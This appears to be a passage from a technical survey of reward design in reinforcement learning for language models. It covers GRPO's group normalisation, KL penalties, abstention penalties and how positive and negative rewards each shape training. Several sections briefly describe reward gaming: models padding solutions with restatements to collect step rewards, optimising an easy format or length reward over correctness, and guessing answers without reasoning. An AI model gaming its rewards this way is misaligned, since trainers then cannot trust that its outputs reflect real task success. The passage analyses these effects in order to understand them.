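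Setlur and colleagues consider VinePPO a special case of their scheme in which the prover is the model itself, and argue that a good separate prover gains much more. They support this with a toy task in which a small network writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and gets a reward of 1 only if they contain a hidden sequence of five. When progress measured by a prover was added to the reward, the network reached perfect accuracy in 350 updates, about ten times as efficiently as with the outcome reward alone. This is a fair test of the idea behind VinePPO, since the comparison run used the network's own step values, estimated from more than 100 continuations each. But the advantage appeared only for provers of intermediate strength, and it relied on near-exact values for the prover too. The paper reports no direct comparison with VinePPO on a language model.

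The disagreement depends largely on how often the model already succeeds. If it almost never does, its chance of success is near zero before and after every step, so estimating that chance more accurately doesn't show which steps helped. A somewhat better prover's success rate can still differ between a good start and a bad one. If the model solves a problem now and then, its own continuations provide the same information without the risk of learning a prover's preferences.

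Sullivan and Koller (2025) go further in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They argue that GRPO already contains an implicit step reward, even when the only explicit reward is for the final answer. The argument needs rollouts in a group to share opening text. If m rollouts contain the same step after identical earlier text, the update pushes on that step m times, and the pushes sum to

m × (mean reward of those m rollouts − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

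The mean reward of the rollouts that pass through a step estimates the chance of success after it. GRPO therefore estimates this chance for shared steps, as VinePPO does, but from solutions it has already sampled instead of extra continuations. For the step 3×12=36, which A, B and D share, the formula gives 3 × (0.667 − 0.75) / 0.433, or about −0.58, the same total as adding the three pushes one at a time.

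The formula is exact only if the trainer gives tokens in different rollouts equal weight, whereas GRPO's original version weights them by solution length. Clipping can also make it inexact once the model has changed from the version that wrote the rollouts. The more serious limit is that two rollouts share a step only if their text is identical up to and including that step. If their first sentences differ, they share no later step, even if both write the same calculation. Without overlap, m is 1 and the implicit step reward is just the solution's own result. In solutions of thousands of tokens, the finer credit therefore goes to the openings, and an error deep in the reasoning gets the same credit as everything around it. The implicit reward also adds no new source of information about steps, because it estimates the model's own chance of success from the final-answer reward. The model therefore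 still learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

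## When the size of a reward affects training

The pens example uses a final-answer reward of 1 or 5 and step rewards of 0.2. How much these numbers matter depends on the training algorithm. Multiplying every reward by ten makes a plain policy gradient ten times as large but does not change GRPO's updates, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In many groups, this division can also erase the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one, or make a bonus of 0.1 affect the update as much as a correct answer does.

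### What survives group normalisation

Suppose the rollouts in a group get only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a fraction ρ of them get H. The mean is ρH + (1 − ρ)L, so the higher reward is above it by (1 − ρ)(H − L) and the lower one is below it by ρ(H − L). The standard deviation is (H − L) × √(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing by it cancels H − L, which leaves

- advantage of a rollout with the higher reward = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)
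- advantage of a rollout with the lower reward = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The advantages depend on how many rollouts got each reward, not on the rewards themselves. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1 and −9.

The same cancellation magnifies small rewards. Many trainers add a small reward for following a format, such as putting the reasoning between tags. Suppose the correct format earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. On a hard problem, all 8 rollouts are wrong, but 4 of them have the correct format. Those 4 get an advantage of +1, and the other 4 get −1. The advantages would be the same if 4 of the 8 had solved the problem. Without the format reward, this group would have had no effect on the model. On problems that the model never solves, the 0.1 reward alone therefore produces a full-sized update.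 *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives a similar analysis, in which a model trained with separate rewards for format and correctness tends to optimize the format reward on problems where correct answers are rare and the format is easy.

When a group contains three or more different rewards, the advantages keep some information about their relative sizes. Suppose 2 of the 8 rollouts are correct and well formatted (1.1), 3 are wrong but well formatted (0.1), and 3 are wrong and badly formatted (0). The advantages are +1.72, −0.47 and −0.68. The format now makes a difference of only about 0.22, because the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. In general, group normalisation removes the effect of adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them all by one. It preserves only the ratios of the gaps between rewards, and a group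 with two different rewards has a single gap and therefore no ratio to preserve.

### When the lucky solution gets a positive advantage

The four solutions to the pen problem have more than two different rewards, so the size of the rewards matters. The step rewards are again +0.2 and −0.2, and a correct answer earns R. Suppose the trainer uses each solution's total as its reward and subtracts the group mean, which is (3R + 1)/4.

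| Solution | Total | Minus the mean, R = 1 | Minus the mean, R = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, sound | R + 0.4 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| B, slips at the end | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| C, right by luck | R − 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| D, A with restatements | R + 1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

With R = 1, training makes C less likely, and with R = 5 it makes C more likely. The change happens at R = 2.6, where C's total reward, R − 0.4, equals the group's average, (3R + 1)/4. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs, so C's advantage becomes −0.53 with R = 1 and +0.25 with R = 5. As R grows, the advantages of A, C and D all approach +0.58, the value they have with a final-answer reward alone.

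Only the ratio between the two kinds of reward matters here. The threshold of 2.6 is 13 times the step reward, so doubling the step reward to 0.4 would raise the threshold to 5.2.

The threshold also depends on which other solutions the model sampled. D's padding raises the mean reward, which makes it harder for C's reward to exceed the mean. Without D in the group, the switch would come at R = 1.2. Without B, every rollout would be right, so R would add the same amount to each reward and cancel out. After normalisation, the advantages of A, C and D would then be +0.12, −1.28 and +1.16 for any R. A large final-answer reward alone therefore can't ensure that the step rewards have little influence. On easy problems, where the model is always right, the step rewards determine the whole update and push the model towards padding.

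### How much each problem counts

Group normalisation also changes how much each problem contributes to training. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work this out for rewards of 0 and 1. If a fraction ρ of the rollouts are right, the update from one problem is

weight × (average slope for right rollouts − average slope for wrong rollouts)

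where the slope is that of a rollout's log-probability, as in the policy gradient. The weight is ρ(1 − ρ) if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and √(ρ(1 − ρ)) if it also divides by the standard deviation. The division therefore changes the strength of a problem's update but not its direction.

A problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 0.25 without the division and 0.5 with it. For a problem that it solves once in 16 attempts, the weights are 0.059 and 0.242. The hard problem therefore counts 23% as much as the medium one without the division and 48% as much with it. The division also raises the relative weight of very easy problems. Across many problems, subtracting the mean alone maximizes the average success rate. GRPO instead maximizes the average of 2 × arcsin(√ρ), where ρ is the model's success rate on a problem. This function rises most steeply when ρ is close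 to 0 or 1.

Heckel and colleagues also tried weights that remain high on hard problems. One replaces the standard deviation with ρ, so every wrong rollout has an advantage of −1, even in a group with no right ones. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model solved about 2.5% of the puzzles at the start and about 80% after training with this weight, compared with about 74% for GRPO and for a version that only subtracts a mean. Weights of this kind also did better on GSM8K when a base model could solve almost none of the problems at first. But they made no notable difference in two experiments with models that already solved 30–40% of the problems. The weighting seems to matter mainly when most of the training problems are hard.

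### Reward size and the KL penalty

In the plain policy gradient, multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Adding a KL penalty gives the rewards a scale. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model then gives a solution y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

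where r(y) is the solution's total reward and π_ref is the reference model's probability. To see why, write the objective as an average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's solutions. At the optimum, this quantity must be the same for every solution. If it were higher for one solution than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the objective. Setting it to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

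The formula contains the reward only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, and β is 0.5. With a reward of 1 for the right answer, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the best model succeeds 45% of the time. Doubling the reward to 2 raises the factor to e⁴, or about 55, and the best model's success rate to 86%.

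When β is small, even a small difference in reward can outweigh the reference model's probabilities. In the first version of the pens example, D earned 0.6 more raw reward than A. At β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, that difference would multiply the odds of D relative to A by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. A penalty with that coefficient would do almost nothing to prevent padding.

The formula applies directly to PPO, whose rewards already include the penalty, so any later rescaling affects both. GRPO normalises the rewards but not the penalty, so doubling the rewards doesn't change the balance between the two. With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, this normalisation has the same effect as setting the reward for a right answer to 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is at least 2. A trainer who wants a GRPO model to stay closer to the reference therefore has to raise β instead of shrinking the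 rewards.

### How large should the penalty for a wrong answer be?

The size of a reward matters most directly when a model is allowed to say that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is more than the 0 for abstaining if q > λ/(1 + λ). The penalty thus sets a confidence threshold.

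| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model that solves the pen problem three times out of four should answer if λ is 1 and abstain if λ is 9. With no penalty, it should always guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this last case describes most tests of language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade each answer as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes that test questions state a threshold t, such as 0.75, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) for a mistake, which is the formula above solved for λ. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) It argues that the threshold has to be in the question because otherwise no single model will be best, since severe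 penalties favor cautious models and mild ones favor bold models. The proposal concerns tests, but trainers can use the same rule as a reward.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models using GRPO with λ = 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and compared this with a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. Under the second scheme, the models soon almost stopped abstaining. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this scheme gives every rollout the same reward, so the model doesn't learn which is better. When a group also contains a correct answer, abstentions get a negative advantage.

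The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could use retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 for wrong answers and abstentions | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −1 for wrong answers, 0 for abstentions | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Giving abstentions a different reward from mistakes halved the share of wrong answers but also lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time.

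Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns *a*, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
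| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model became more cautious as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. The paper concludes that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but it measures truthfulness as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the run with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2. The choice of reward depends on how harmful mistakes are to the user.

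### How group normalisation hides the penalty

Each of these runs has one fixed threshold. A more flexible model would take the threshold from the prompt, so that a user could ask for 50% confidence in one case and 90% in another. Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT) was an earlier attempt to train such a model with GRPO. It put a random target p in each prompt and set the penalty to p/(1 − p). The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target.

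*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to group normalisation. Most groups in the study contained only one or two different rewards. When a group contains only right and wrong answers, or only wrong answers and abstentions, normalisation cancels out the size of the penalty. The size still matters only in groups with all three outcomes, which were rare and became rarer during training.

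A group of two rollouts shows how much this can matter. Suppose one rollout abstains and the other answers, with a chance q of being right. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the abstention's advantage is −1/2 when the answer is right and +λ/2 when it is wrong. The average is

(λ(1 − q) − q)/2

which is positive when q is below λ/(1 + λ), as it should be. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the two advantages become −1 and +1, and their average is 1 − 2q. The model then learns to abstain whenever its chance is below 50%, whatever the penalty. In effect, normalisation has turned every λ into 1. The same thing happens in larger groups if right and wrong answers rarely occur together.

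When all three outcomes do occur in the same group, the penalty works as intended. Suppose that out of 8 rollouts, 4 are right, 2 abstain and 2 are wrong. Two thirds of the answers are right, so abstaining is worse than answering at λ = 1 and better at λ = 9. The normalised advantage of an abstention is −0.30 at λ = 1 and +0.42 at λ = 9. Such groups may explain why changing the abstention reward still had an effect in *TruthRL*. *TruthRL* used a single value throughout each run, so even a weak signal could accumulate. In ERT, one model has to learn different behavior for different targets from the few groups that distinguish them.

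### RLEC's remedy

He and colleagues call their method RLEC. It subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty produces a larger advantage. This creates a new problem, because the penalty p/(1 − p) is 9 at a target of 0.9 and grows without limit as the target approaches 1. A few prompts with high targets could then dominate the update. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − p)ᵇ:

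- correct answer: (1 − p)ᵇ
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The expected reward for answering is (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − p). This is positive exactly when q exceeds p, so the threshold is the same for every b. The table shows how the rewards for right and wrong answers change.

| Target p | b = 0, right and wrong | b = 1, right and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
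| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

With b = 1, no penalty exceeds 1, but the training signal at high targets is also weaker. At p = 0.9, the average push towards or away from abstaining is a tenth as strong as with b = 0. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model learns to distinguish the targets early and the updates become more stable later.

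He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 examples, half of them math problems and half questions about supplied paragraphs. They sampled 8 rollouts per prompt, used no KL penalty and drew targets from 0 to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The target had little effect on models trained with ERT, TruthRL's reward or a correctness reward alone.

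RLEC reduced the model's ability to answer only slightly. With a target of 0, which means the model should always answer, its accuracy over all the questions was 57.4%, against 58.2% for training on correctness alone. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The model trained with RLEC also responded to small changes in the target. When He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01 on AIME competition problems, the abstention rate rose steadily, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range the model had not been trained on.

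But the 81% accuracy was still below the 90% target in the prompt. The shortfall was worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where it averaged 0.381 across all targets, barely better than the 0.389 of the model trained on correctness alone. RLEC abstained more often on these questions, but the answers it did give were almost as unreliable. The right penalty can teach a model to act on its confidence, but only if that confidence helps predict whether the answer is right.

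The ablations support the account of normalisation as a partial explanation. When He and colleagues put the division by the standard deviation back into RLEC, the abstention rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 nearly coincided again. Doubling ERT's group size to 16 didn't separate the rates, even on mathematics problems, where more groups kept all three outcomes. But the rates also coincided without the division when b stayed at 1. The two-rollout calculation gives the correct threshold in that case, so the training signal was correct but apparently too weak to learn from in five passes through the data.

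The evidence for the schedule itself is weaker. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it distinguished them only after about 400 training steps, but ended with slightly smaller shortfalls than the scheduled version. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it preserved about 0.8 points more accuracy on average across the benchmarks. They trained each setting only once, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

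A trainer can also avoid choosing a penalty by having the model report its confidence c along with its answer. A method called RLCR uses the reward

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. He and colleagues show that this reward covers every threshold at once. Suppose a program accepts the answer whenever c is at least p, and scores an accepted answer as 1 − p if right and −p if wrong. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2, which is exactly half of RLCR's reward. The penalty never exceeds 1, and the threshold can wait until the model is in use.

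With 4 billion parameters, the RLCR model had a higher average score under this scoring rule than the RLEC model (0.235 against 0.214 over all the questions), but it missed the targets by more. With 30 billion parameters, RLEC did better on both measures. The RLCR model's confidence values came only in steps of 0.1, which limits how finely a program can set the threshold.

### Combining rewards for different things

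The same question about relative size applies to format rewards. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's account of its reasoning model, a response in the wrong format earns 0 and is not graded further, while one in the correct format earns 0.1 and is then graded. Group normalisation would magnify this 0.1 whenever all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong. The format reward may also be unnecessary. Heckel and colleagues dropped a format reward of 0.1 from the original recipe for their arithmetic puzzles, and their models still learned to solve most of the puzzles.

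In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the relative size of two rewards affects training. They trained models to call software tools, using GRPO with 4 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The first reward was 1 for the correct format and 0 otherwise. The second, between −3 and 3, measured how closely the tool names, parameter names and values matched a reference. Because the second reward gives partial credit, groups of rollouts often contain more than two different totals, and normalisation preserves its scale relative to the format reward.

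They compared this design with three others. The first limited the correctness reward to between −1 and 1 throughout training. The second used this smaller range for the first 30 training steps, then restored the full range and halved the format reward. The third started with equal scales and gradually shifted the weight to correctness. The table gives overall accuracy (%) on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

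| Model | −3 to 3 | −1 to 1 | Sudden switch | Gradual shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20 | 39.47 | 38.85 | 45.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98 | 51.76 | 50.66 | 53.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10 | 42.47 | 41.33 | 46.85 |

Shrinking the correctness reward lowered accuracy on all three models, by less than 2 points on the two larger ones and by almost 7 on the smallest. The smallest model's drop was largely because it became worse at recognizing when none of the available tools was relevant. Its success rate at this fell from 56% to 16%, while its accuracy on several other kinds of call hardly changed. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward scales should change gradually. The sudden switch did worst on every model, but the gradual shift was better than fixed scales on only two of the three. The table has no error bars, so the differences of about a point are weak evidence.

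In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each reward separately within a group, whereas GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards. Suppose a group has two rollouts and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It gives the same advantages if the first rollout earns only one reward. GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, so the advantages are ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second. It then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which keeps this difference.

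The weights also work differently in GDPO, because the trainer multiplies each reward by its weight after normalising it. If the format has a weight of 0.1 and all the answers in a group are wrong, the format contributes only ±0.1 before the final rescaling, instead of the ±1 it would contribute in GRPO. The raw size of each reward no longer matters. GDPO would therefore suit a trainer who wants to use weights to control how much each reward counts, but it would still erase an abstention penalty like RLEC's.

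Normalising each reward separately does not always preserve the differences between rollouts. The paper gives an example with three rollouts, in which the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the paper claims that GDPO would not. With equal weights, however, each rollout's two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero, so GDPO also gives all three an advantage of zero.

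Liu and colleagues repeated the *ToolRL* experiment five times with each algorithm. The table gives average results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Algorithm | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

GDPO's advantage is modest, and on the 3-billion-parameter model it shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. More strikingly, the model never learned the format without division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward was small compared with the correctness reward and was not magnified without the division. Removing the standard deviation made RLEC work because the sizes of its rewards carried information that the model needed. In this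 experiment the same step did harm, since the smaller reward apparently had to be magnified for the model to learn the format.

Reward weights alone may not control what the model learns first. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and another reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell. Before training, the model solved 29.8% of AIME problems. Training with GDPO shortened its solutions and left it solving 29.4%, while training with GRPO lowered the figure to 23.1%.

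They then lowered the weight of the length reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME solutions by at most 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain this. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, only the length reward varies, so normalising cancels out its weight. But GDPO applies its weights after normalising and was almost as insensitive. Liu and colleagues think that the model optimises for whichever reward is easier to earn. Accuracy on AIME improved by 3 to 5 points when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. A later section covers this kind of condition.

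## What positive and negative rewards each teach

A trainer can reward right solutions, penalize wrong ones, or do both. Some researchers argue that models learn more from the penalties than people assumed. Testing this claim requires some care because a reward and the advantage computed from it can have opposite signs.

### Negative rewards and negative advantages

The scorer can give a solution a negative reward, but it is a negative advantage that makes the solution less likely. In the pens example with a final-answer reward alone, B got a reward of 0, which became an advantage of −0.75 once the trainer subtracted the group mean.

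The opposite can happen when every rollout in a group is bad. Suppose all the answers are wrong, with step penalties totaling −0.2 for half the rollouts and −0.6 for the other half. The mean is −0.4, so a reward of −0.2 becomes an advantage of +0.2, and training makes those wrong solutions more likely. *ConfClip* (2025) describes this failure with a reward that penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. On hard problems, where most answers in a group were wrong, normalization gave hesitant mistakes a positive advantage, and the model then tended to give wrong answers with low confidence.

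If right answers all get one reward and wrong answers all get a lower one, subtracting the mean reward gives right answers positive advantages and wrong answers negative ones, whatever the two values are. Without this baseline, rewards of 1 and 0 produce updates only from right answers, and rewards of 0 and −1 produce updates only from wrong ones.

### How one update changes the next token

A language model gives each possible next token v a score z_v, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

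π_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The log-probability of the sampled token y is therefore z_y − log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). Its slope is 1 − π_y with respect to the token's own score and −π_v with respect to the score of any other token v. The policy gradient multiplies these slopes by the advantage A. With a step size of η, the scores change as follows:

- sampled token y: ηA(1 − π_y)
- every other token v: −ηAπ_v

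A positive advantage raises the sampled token's score and lowers all the others. A negative advantage does the opposite, raising the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities.

Suppose the model starts its solution to the pen problem with "Multiply", "Add" or "Divide". Multiplying 3 by 12 and adding 12 three times both lead to the correct answer, 31, but dividing does not. The table shows the effect of one deliberately large update, with ηA equal to +1 or −1.

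| First word | Before | After rewarding "Multiply" | After penalizing "Divide" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply (right) | 50% | 68% | 62% |
| Add (right) | 30% | 18% | 31% |
| Divide (wrong) | 20% | 14% | 7% |

Rewarding "Multiply" makes "Add" less likely, even though "Add" is also right. Penalizing "Divide" makes both right words more likely, but "Multiply" gains more. Its score rises by 0.5, which increases its probability by 12 percentage points, while the score of "Add" rises by 0.3, which increases its probability by less than 1 point. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

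A penalty can even reduce the probability of a right alternative. If "Divide" starts at 2%, "Add" at 8% and the third word at 90%, the same penalty on "Divide" moves them to 0.3%, 4% and 96%. "Add" and "Divide" both lose probability to the word that was already dominant. *SPS* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning for language models and calls it the *squeezing effect*. It occurs when the penalized token is unlikely. A model rarely samples such tokens, so the effect should be less common when the model samples its own solutions.

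### Why the average effect is the same

The table compares single updates, but training averages over many samples. Without a baseline, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same average changes as rewards of 0 and −1. With rewards of 1 and 0, "Multiply" comes up half the time and changes the three scores by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. "Add" comes up 30% of the time and changes them by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. The average changes are +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. With rewards of 0 and −1, only "Divide" causes an update. It comes up 20% of the time and changes the scores by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.8, which gives the same averages.

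Rewarding right solutions and penalizing wrong ones would teach a model the same thing on any given problem if the trainer could sample without limit and updated the model only once per batch. The rewards in the two schemes differ by a constant, and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update.

Real training differs from this ideal because it uses only a few samples per problem, makes several updates from each batch, and may weight problems differently depending on how many solutions it keeps. Sampling noise also affects rewards and penalties differently. If the model always solves a problem, penalties produce no update, but rewards keep pushing it towards whichever right solutions were sampled. If it never solves the problem, only penalties produce updates, pushing it away from whichever mistakes were sampled. In both cases the updates average to zero, so they are pure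 noise. Training on right solutions alone should therefore be noisier on easy problems, and training on wrong solutions alone should be noisier on hard ones.

### Training on wrong solutions alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested positive and negative rewards separately. The researchers sampled 8 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and updated the model using only the right solutions or only the wrong ones. They had to turn off normalisation because it would have reduced every advantage to zero.

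The table gives *pass@k* (%) for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k also depends on how varied the solutions are. The last row is for a mixture described below.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
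| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model trained only on its wrong solutions almost matched GRPO on single attempts and matched the untrained model's pass@256 on MATH. The model trained only on correct solutions also improved on single attempts, but its pass@k on MATH fell below the untrained model's from k = 4 onward. Its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped quickly, whereas training on wrong solutions kept entropy close to its original level.

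The differences on AIME 2025 at k = 256 are weak evidence because the contest has only 30 problems. Training on wrong solutions alone scored 53.3%, which is one problem more than GRPO's 50.0%. The MATH results are better evidence, and there the penalties preserved the model's range without extending it.

The contrast was larger in a second model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its thinking mode off. Training on wrong solutions alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and the model's 94.5% with thinking mode on. Training on right solutions alone did not improve the score. In this case, the penalties brought out an ability the model already had.

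Zhu and colleagues then combined positive and negative rewards in *Weighted-REINFORCE*. It modifies REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, by multiplying the reward for right solutions by 0.1, so a right solution gets +0.1 and a wrong one gets −1. Weighted-REINFORCE had the best or joint-best pass@k on MATH up to k = 64, and on AIME 2025 at every k except 1.

This weighting amounts to using a fixed baseline of 0.82. Rewards of +1 and −1 then give advantages of +0.18 and −1.82, which have the same ratio of 1 to 10. This baseline is correct for a model that succeeds 91% of the time, so the weighting suits problems that the model usually solves.

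### The same test on other models

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on different math problems and got less favorable results. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for training on both kinds of solution. The table shows how the training reward changed.

| Model | Right solutions only | Wrong solutions only | Both |
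| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rose | Rose | Rose most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fell sharply, then recovered | Fluctuated without progress | Rose |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fell | Fell | Rose |

When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on right solutions, it learned to guess the answer without showing any reasoning, which explains how its reward recovered. Training on wrong solutions led it to write garbled text. Tang and colleagues suggest that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common.

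Training on wrong solutions alone therefore worked well only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had been trained on a lot of reasoning data before reinforcement learning. Even on that model, its pass@32 was only comparable to DAPO's. This supports the view that the effect of penalties depends on what the base model has already learned, since a penalty marks one continuation as wrong and the model's existing probabilities determine what replaces it. But the setups also differed. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 mini-batches, against 4 in the earlier study, so their later updates used solutions generated by an older version of the model. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of updates on wrong solutions alone, a problem that Weighted-REINFORCE avoided.

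All of these one-sided experiments used Qwen models, including the distilled one, which was further trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues list their focus on Qwen as a limitation and recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge.

### Scaling the two sides

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both kinds of solution while multiplying the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Larger positive advantages made the training reward rise faster but lowered entropy. Larger negative advantages kept entropy higher but slowed the rise in reward. Doubling the positive advantages had much the same effect as halving the negative ones, so the ratio between them mattered more than their absolute sizes.

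Accuracy on problems outside the training set was highest when the multiplier on positive advantages was half that on negative ones. Weighted-REINFORCE favors penalties much more heavily, with a ratio of 1 to 10. Tang and colleagues also tested Weighted-REINFORCE on their three models, where its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's. The improvement is consistent across the models but small relative to the reported uncertainties of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

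The effect on entropy also depends on which tokens the trainer emphasizes. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of the 20% most likely or 20% least likely tokens in each solution by a weight. The table shows how entropy changed as they increased that weight.

| Tokens given more weight | Likely tokens | Unlikely tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In right solutions | Falls faster | Rises |
| In wrong solutions | Rises | Falls |

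The softmax formulas predict this pattern. Rewarding a likely token or penalizing an unlikely one strengthens the model's existing preference, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one weakens it. Whether an update reduces variety therefore depends on how likely the token already was, as well as on whether it was rewarded or penalized.

Tang and colleagues used this result in a method called A3PO. It doubles the advantages of unlikely tokens in right solutions and of likely tokens in wrong ones, then returns both to normal over 200 training steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2% on three math benchmarks, against 48.3% with neither change. Removing either change lowered the average to 50.8%, so the changes to rewards and to penalties contributed equally in this experiment. Tang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, so all these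 scores are probably somewhat high.

### GRAIL and the tokens in wrong solutions

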